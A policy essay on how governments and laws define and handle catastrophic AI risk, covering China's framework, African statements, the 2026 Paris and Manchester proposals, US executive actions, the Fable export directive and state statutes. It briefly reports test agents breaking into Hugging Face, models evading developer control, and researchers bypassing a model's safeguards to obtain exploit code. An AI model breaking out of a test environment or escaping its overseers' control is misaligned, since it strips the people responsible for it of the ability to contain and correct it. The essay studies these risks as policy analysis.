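China signed at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi but not at Seoul. Its domestic documents suggest that it was still concerned about losing control of AI. In September 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which separates risks inherent in the technology, such as opaque models and poisoned data, from risks that arise from its use. The latter include "cognitive" risks, such as manipulation of public opinion, and the danger that AI will help non-experts make nuclear, biological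 or chemical weapons.

The committee classed loss of control as an ethical risk. It did not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The revised framework of September 2025 made preventing loss of control a basic principle and described a loss of control that could threaten human survival and development. This wording is closer to the language of existential risk than anything in the summit declarations.

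It is hard to tell how much weight Beijing gives this language. The framework is guidance without penalties, while China's binding rules on chatbots deal largely with content, including political content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials can use it for a runaway model, a data leak or a threat to the Communist Party. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about development, infrastructure and the role of the United Nations. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for better monitoring of AI risks, but in general terms.

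### What African governments talk about

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries at Bletchley, and all three joined the Seoul statement. At home, their leaders have talked about AI quite differently. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements on AI made by ten African states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as the national strategies of 13 countries and the African Union's own strategy.

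They read each document in full and coded it for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. They considered using software to find topics but judged the collection too small and varied for this. They then sorted the speakers into three groups.

| Speeches and statements | Governments |
| --- | --- |
| Growth first, little on risk | Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda |
| Growth, with substantial attention to governance | Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda |
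| Greater emphasis on ethics and regulation | South Africa, Kenya, Morocco, African Union |

All 13 national strategies put a high emphasis on development, and six put a low emphasis on safety. Nigeria linked AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the common priority when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." When governments discussed risks, they focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and seldom on the dangers of increasingly capable frontier systems.

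The evidence is modest. It consists of 35 documents from 11 governments, about three each, and the ratings depend on the researchers' judgment. Iluobe and Selvan excluded some material because of language, and they warn that public statements may not match what governments do. Ethiopia is a good example of the difficulty, because they rated its attention to safety as low in speeches but medium to high in its strategy.

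Even so, the study suggests that African leaders say little about AI catastrophe, including those whose countries have signed declarations about it. The Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on catastrophe also omits what worries some of them most. Kenya's strategy identifies "data colonialism", labor displacement and the power of technology platforms as problems. These could badly harm a country even if no model helped a terrorist or escaped its developer's control.

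One explanation is that safety is a luxury for governments short of hospitals and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but point out that Africa already faces disinformation and misuse of surveillance, and is becoming more dependent on foreign technology. They think neglecting frontier risks is a mistake, partly because other countries are writing the rules with little African input. The luxury argument is more persuasive for frontier models, because a government like Kenya's can do little about how a company in San Francisco trains them. It can still regulate how Kenyan employers and political campaigns use models that have already been released.

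### The proposals of November 2026

After the break-ins and warnings of the summer and early fall, governments addressed catastrophic risk again in more detailed texts. On November 9, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text on the Dutch government's page *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories single out misuse in the "cyber and CBRN domains", meaning hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also name misalignment and "loss of control", but they do not use the word "catastrophic".

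The Paris Call asks much more of companies than the Bletchley Declaration did. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment therefore covers systems the public never sees, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. Governments commit to give whistleblowers confidential channels, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

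Other passages are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". All signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but this promise has little effect in a country whose authorities have set none. The French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power.

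Accounts differ even on who signed. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies. Its three additional countries are Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose leaders attended the meeting, so the government may have counted everyone who took part. Two weeks later, Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government. On any count, the initial signatories did not include the United States, China, Google or Meta.

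On November 23, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries for a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

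Participants at the Bridgetown summit discussed both the worries of poorer countries and the fear of losing control of AI. They wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and regional pools of computing chips so that every country could have some access, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres also described a shift of power from states to "a small number of companies and persons", as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. A UN official told the summit that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six.

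A week later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is "a force for good" and out of the hands of bad actors.

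Burnham's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, formerly Sunak's AI Safety Institute. Its experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is a firmer basis than the one-sentence statement Sunak quoted in 2023, but it is still a judgment about systems that do not yet exist.

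Burnham hopes to secure agreement at a summit on November 27 and 28, 2027, but has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. President Trump has already dismissed the idea. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Is vague wording worth having?

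Defenders of texts like the Bletchley Declaration argue that vague wording lets rivals agree, and that agreement makes more exact commitments possible later. The ozone agreements are a good precedent. A 1985 convention required no cuts in any chemical, and two years later governments agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol. But in the UN climate convention of 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining the term, and they took until 2010 to agree on a limit of two degrees of warming. An 18-year delay would be much too long by Burnham's account of the pace of AI.

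The record on AI supports part of the defense. The Bletchley participants agreed to meet again, and at the next meeting ministers described the dangers in terms that researchers could test. The companies' promise to publish a specific document, a safety framework, by a set date also had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit had little to do with theirs. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, included at least 11 companies by March 2025.

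The ministers' promise on thresholds also had a date, but it was only an "ambition" to develop proposals, so nobody broke a commitment when no thresholds appeared. This supports the critics' reply that vague wording commits no one. It also makes such declarations poor evidence of what governments believe, since a government can sign one without expecting to change anything.

Governments sometimes reject vague statements and accept precise ones. The United States and Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, although it required almost nothing of them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the leaders of the two most powerful AI states, affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrow and easy to understand, but neither side offered a way to verify it.

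The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, backed by 11 former heads of state and ministers, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on specific things AI must never do. None of the November texts contains such a list. The Paris Call comes closest to setting specific duties, but it has far fewer signatories than the Delhi text, and neither superpower signed it.

To give the Paris Call some force, Macron argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. But the signatories did not define when outside evaluation is "appropriate", so a regulator would have to decide that before turning away a company for refusing evaluation.

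## Catastrophe as a national security risk

The United States made almost no commitments at the AI summits, yet on a Friday evening in June 2026 its government forced one of the world's most capable AI models offline. Officials could act this quickly because they treated the model as a national security threat, meaning a danger to a state's armed forces, secrets, vital infrastructure or position against rivals. Deaths and financial losses matter, but a harm can threaten national security without causing either.

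Treating catastrophic AI risk as a national security matter also changes which agencies act and what powers they use. Defense and intelligence agencies can keep secret the rules and the reasons for decisions that a product regulator would normally publish. Governments can also use export controls to restrict what foreigners may receive, and use procurement to punish a software supplier by refusing to buy from it.

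National security risk and catastrophic risk overlap only in part. If a foreign spy stole the weights of an unreleased model, officials would rightly call it a serious security breach even though nobody had died. If a faulty update to an AI system that sets drug doses killed 2,000 hospital patients, most people would call it a catastrophe, but no enemy would be behind it and intelligence agencies would have little to contribute. An engineered pandemic would count as both. A model that escapes its developer's control is a harder case. It could do as much damage as a hostile state, but much of national security practice consists of deterring opponents, spying on them or denying them technology, and none of this works well against a fault in one's own product.

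### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treated security as one concern among many. Its opening lists "risks to national security" alongside fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and weaker competition. But the order's main duties for AI developers were based on security law.

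Those duties applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". Export officials use "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military uses. A model qualified if its developer had trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), if it had at least tens of billions of weights, and if it was useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such capabilities:

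- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The last of these needs no malicious user, so drafters can include loss of control in a security definition. A model also counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block users from the dangerous capabilities. That was sensible because people can often get around safeguards, an issue the government and Anthropic argued about at length in 2026.

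The reporting duty was instead based on computation, covering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in less than 12 days, also had to report.

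Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and demand information from it for national defense, as the legal authority for the order. This let him act without a vote in Congress, but it also limited what he could require. Companies had to report, but the order gave officials no power to block a release. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

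According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". This ended the country's first reporting rule for frontier models after less than 15 months.

### From safety to security in 2025

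Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit at which JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing" about safety. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House published its AI Action Plan in July. Much of the technical work continued after all three changes.

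| Change | Work that continued | Work dropped | Work added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks; research on keeping AI under control | Bias and freedom of speech | A team on criminal misuse, such as fraud and child abuse images |
| US CAISI | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Fairness, and safety as a general mission | Tests of foreign models for back doors and covert influence; resisting foreign rules that burden American firms |
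| AI Action Plan | Government tests for weapons and cyber risks; screening of DNA orders | Misinformation, diversity and climate change, which officials were to delete from the government's guide to AI risk | Exports of American AI to allies; faster construction of data centers |

The British institute's work changed less than its new name implies. It kept its researchers who study loss of control, and its experts later supplied the warning that Andy Burnham cited in November 2026. The American institute changed more. In March 2025, before it was renamed, officials removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills they wanted from its outside partners. When CAISI examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, it measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives as well as how easily attackers could hijack them.

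The Action Plan repeats the first two examples in Biden's order, weapons and hacking, almost unchanged, but leaves out evasion of human control. It still calls for research into making AI systems more understandable and controllable, partly because armed forces cannot depend on a system whose behavior they cannot predict. An official could therefore still fund work on loss of control by describing it as research on military reliability.

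By then, companies had also adopted the language of national security, using it to argue both for testing models and for overriding state AI laws. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* collected their advice to the White House from March 2025. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model for "national security uses and misuses", and to make testing compulsory if there was evidence of critical risks. Google wanted a national framework, focused on security, to replace state laws on frontier models. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws took a similar approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by tying American leadership in AI to security and "dominance".

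### Mythos and the order of June 2

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its frontier model Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and linked several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix their systems first. No law required Anthropic to withhold the model or to share it with these organizations. The company warned of severe consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security" if such capabilities spread, and added that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead.

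Anthropic was an odd partner for Washington at the time. In February, after contract talks collapsed, Trump had banned federal use of its models and the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge blocked the ban in March as "First Amendment retaliation", and an appeals court sided with the military in April, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The dispute shows that the government can label a company a security risk without finding a dangerous capability in its models.

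On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing scheme. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Officials must develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was only mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although it would have met Biden's definition.

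Under the executive order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which can happen well before public release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also states that the scheme does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

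### The directive of June 12

Ten days later, on June 12, the government imposed a licensing requirement through a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either version of a model Anthropic had released on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected defenders of critical software. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

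Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, everything the directive denied foreigners was already available from a Chinese company. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the report, but the comparison is specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published no evidence against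 it.

The legal basis was also new. The department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two problems. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as a controlled technology. And in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

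On June 26 the department let a group of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. At Bletchley, governments had used that word for a system's fit with human intent, and a model could serve American interests while still doing something its users didn't want.

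OpenAI, at the government's request and without a directive, first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that remark alongside Anthropic's call for a transparent procedure in law. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to how officials used that power.

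By August the administration had finished its voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part.

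### The cryptography findings

Secrecy was better justified in December. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

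Three days earlier, the NSA and two other agencies had said in a public statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. The two assessments are compatible because spies already collect encrypted messages that they cannot yet read, so a weakness that becomes practical in 2030 could expose a secret sent in 2026. Still, the warnings caused enough confusion that security experts appealed for calm, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

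The official remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and does not have the new weaknesses. An organization can do this without knowing which algorithm is weak, but it cannot easily tell which of its systems to fix first, and that matters a lot to a hospital with a small budget. AP's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and could say only that it was "a big deal".

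The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted such work confined to small teams in close contact with it. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) noted that the NSA did not immediately respond to questions and that the companies appeared to be continuing their tests. The companies' statement mentions consultation but no pause, and it cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

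An agency that reads foreign communications can use weaknesses nobody else knows about, so outsiders have reason to be wary when it asks to supervise the search for them. In this case, the agency publicly advised repairing the systems quickly, which would make the weaknesses less useful to it. The companies' practice also suggests that the level of secrecy depended on how dangerous a finding was. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on two algorithms, neither of which affected any system in use.

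### Speed, support and secrecy

The strongest argument for the security framing is that it persuades people who are not persuaded by talk of extinction. Biden and Trump disagreed about most of AI policy, but both had government scientists test whether AI models could help with weapons and hacking. In September 2026 Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, but by December his officials were urging the country to replace its cryptography because of what AI had found.

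Treating catastrophe as a national security risk also lets governments act quickly. The European Union took about three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, while the Commerce Department restricted Fable three days after its release. In June, intelligence agencies warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks on advanced systems was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. If they are right, a legislature alone will be too slow. But the Fable directive is a poor argument for speed, since the government and the company spent the next two weeks reviewing evidence that officials could have checked first.

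The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this pattern securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), in which a leader presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and the leader gains permission to set ordinary political rules aside. The threat can be real, but the objection is that once people accept it, they stop asking whether the measure is legal, proportionate or likely to work. The June directive fits the description well because it had no published criteria, no hearing and a legal theory that contradicted the department's own advice. The cryptography findings fit it less well, because security researchers routinely keep a flaw quiet until people have had time to fix it.

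Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, concedes that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), she objects to a review that depends on officials' discretion and on relationships with them, without published thresholds or time limits. Her best evidence is the history of export controls. For decades, governments published the encryption key length or chip performance that triggered a rule, but kept their assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials would try to break a code.

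Hacking skill is harder to reduce to one number than the length of an encryption key, and a developer who knew the passing score might train a model to fall just short of it. That is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but it does not explain why the White House would not tell the public who had seen the framework. Members of Congress also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

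Accidents are a more serious gap. Nothing in the June 2 order would prevent the hospital deaths caused by a faulty update, and it would have done little about the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The order lets the government examine models before developers share them with partners, but it sets no rules for how developers must contain models in their own laboratories. Drafters could add such rules, as the third example in Biden's definition shows, but officials looking for enemies are likely to do so last. Bias, consumer fraud and lost jobs, which Biden's order named in its opening lines, have mostly disappeared from federal documents about frontier models.

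Critics also fear that the framing feeds rivalry between states. Jay Clayton, one of the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, argued that not being first increases the risks, especially from adversaries, according to the Greek site Newsbeast's *«Θα απαγορεύσουμε επίσημα τον όρο “Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη”»*. The group's name reflects a September order. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order tells federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence" but does not change the legal meaning for now. If Chinese officials reason as Clayton does, each government will see the other's progress as a danger, think it safer to hurry, and regard time spent on testing as a disadvantage.

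That outcome is avoidable. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons because each thought the other dangerous, and the security officials who planned for war also negotiated the limits. Allies can also share secrets, as when British officials confirmed in December that the cryptographic discovery was new and valid. But in June, after Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, the US government shut out British citizens along with all other foreigners.

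## Catastrophic risk in American law: deaths, dollars and causes

The officials who restricted Fable in June 2026 never published a standard for how dangerous a model had to be. California had written one into law in September 2025. Its SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of a kind listed in the law. New York and Illinois have enacted nearly the same wording, and the leading federal bill uses most of it.

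What the law covers depends more on its list of causes than on its thresholds for deaths and dollar damage, though the thresholds get most of the attention. A mistake by an AI model could kill thousands of people without meeting the definition of catastrophic risk.

### What each part of the definition does

The definition concerns risk, so it can apply to a model that has never hurt anyone. AGORA's copy of the statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers generally call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, so what counts as foreseeable changes with experience. Before July 2026 a developer might have argued that nobody could expect test agents to break into another company, but that argument would be very hard to make after the attack on Hugging Face.

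"Material" is harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of helping to start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, about twice the threshold, although in almost every year no one would die. A developer could argue that the risk is too unlikely to be material, while a regulator could point to the expected deaths. SB 53 gives no rule for choosing between these readings. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk, which sounds like a lower standard but is open to the same dispute.

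The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, so the definition covers a model that escapes control during training or is stolen from a server. The model must contribute materially to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. If a terrorist group released a nerve agent, the group would be chiefly to blame, but a model that solved its production problem would have contributed materially. Minor help, such as proofreading the group's manifesto, would not count.

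Most of SB 53 covers only dangers from frontier models, so the threshold of 10^26 operations applies. The chapter on whistleblowers repeats the law's definition of catastrophic risk but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", which has no compute threshold. This difference became important when Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models from that year fell below the threshold. An Anthropic employee who assesses such risks could be legally protected when reporting a danger from a model that the rest of the law does not cover.

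Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold of more than 50, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would meet it. The statute does not define a serious injury. Property can be tangible or intangible, which should include money in a bank account. It is less clear whether lost income counts, because an outage that closed factories for a week could cost billions in sales without damaging or taking anyone's property.

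The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators then narrowed the definition. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. If other foundation models counted as sources, every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's. Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded. So is harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, though this adds little because the definition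 already requires a material contribution. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as a loss of property.

### From "critical harm" to 50 people

This family of definitions began with SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version used the term "hazardous capability", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as a model's ability to enable certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without it. The version that legislators passed used the term "critical harm", which the legal blog Inside Global Tech summarizes as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by an unsupervised model. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties, and it also covered other grave harms of comparable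 severity.

A catch-all clause is appealing when nobody knows what a new technology will do. This one would probably have covered a model that killed thousands of patients by mistake. But a developer cannot know in advance which harms officials will consider comparable, and every later text has dropped the clause.

New York's legislature kept the term "critical harm" in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" (bill text, New York State Senate). The harm had to involve either CBRN weapons (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*) or conduct by a model that would be a crime under New York's penal code if a human did it (Transparency Coalition, *Guide to the RAISE Act*, 2025). The harm did not have to come from a single incident.

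In July 2025, the threshold in California's SB 53 was also more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. By September, legislators had lowered the number to 50, which widened the definition, but they had narrowed nearly everything else.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the model must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Create or use CBRN weapons; conduct or instruct attacks on critical infrastructure; commit unsupervised crimes; or cause comparable harm |
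| RAISE Act, first version, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Enable CBRN weapons; commit crimes without meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Give expert-level CBRN help; conduct or assist in a cyberattack; commit serious crimes with limited human intervention; evade control |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Give expert-level CBRN help; commit an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evade control |
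| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as enacted SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as enacted SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Give CBRN or cyber weapon help that is "not publicly available"; commit an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evade control |

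Two changes to SB 53 between July and September narrowed its definition of catastrophic risk. The July draft let officials add up the harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the final law refers only to a single incident. The draft also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whereas the law covers a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully oversees it. If a criminal directed a frontier model, step by step, to shut down a power grid, and 300 people died in the cold, the attack would fall outside California's definition, although it is among the first examples most people would think of. The model would not have helped with a CBRN weapon, a human would have been in charge, and the model would have done what its user wanted.

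New York also settled on a threshold of 50 casualties, after Governor Kathy Hochul sought changes to the RAISE Act. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* follows California's almost word for word, including the clause about equity.

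Illinois copied the definition too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version one chamber sent to the other, has the same causes and exclusions as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's amendments, but some of its duties, including outside audits, start only in 2028.

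The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, makes two changes to the part about weapons. One adds cyber weapons to the list, so the law would probably cover the criminal's attack on the power grid again. But the bill's definitions don't include cyber weapons, so a court would have to decide whether a few lines of code that exploit a known flaw count as one.

The bill also replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is "not publicly available". The federal test is therefore whether people could get the help anyway, rather than how good it is. A fairly simple but unpublished tip about growing a virus might count under the federal bill but not in California. The new phrase could also give developers a defense that the sponsors may not have intended. When the government restricted Fable, Anthropic replied that weaker models, including a Chinese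 one, could write the same exploit. A lawyer could argue that such help is publicly available. The bill's separate exclusion for public information rules out that argument by requiring a source other than a foundation model. The clause on weapons does not repeat this requirement, though drafters could easily add it.

### The reasons legislators gave

Legislators have explained the causes much better than the death and dollar figures. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice on regulating frontier models. They recommended concentrating on marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly's privacy committee applied this idea to SB 53. A search engine might lead someone to a list of the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person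 through making a new one. A large cyberattack once required a skilled programmer, but a model might now find the weaknesses and write the code itself.

That is a good reason to single out weapons and autonomous attacks, but the committee's evidence for it was mixed. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students with chatbots took an hour to identify four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and ways to make them. The exercise had no comparison group limited to search engines, so it could not measure how much risk the chatbots added. The committee also cited researchers who altered a drug-discovery system to favor toxic molecules and got 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. SB 53 would not apply to that system, a specialized tool, because the law covers only models "designed for generality of output". Biden's 2023 order had partly addressed this problem by setting a lower threshold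 for biological models.

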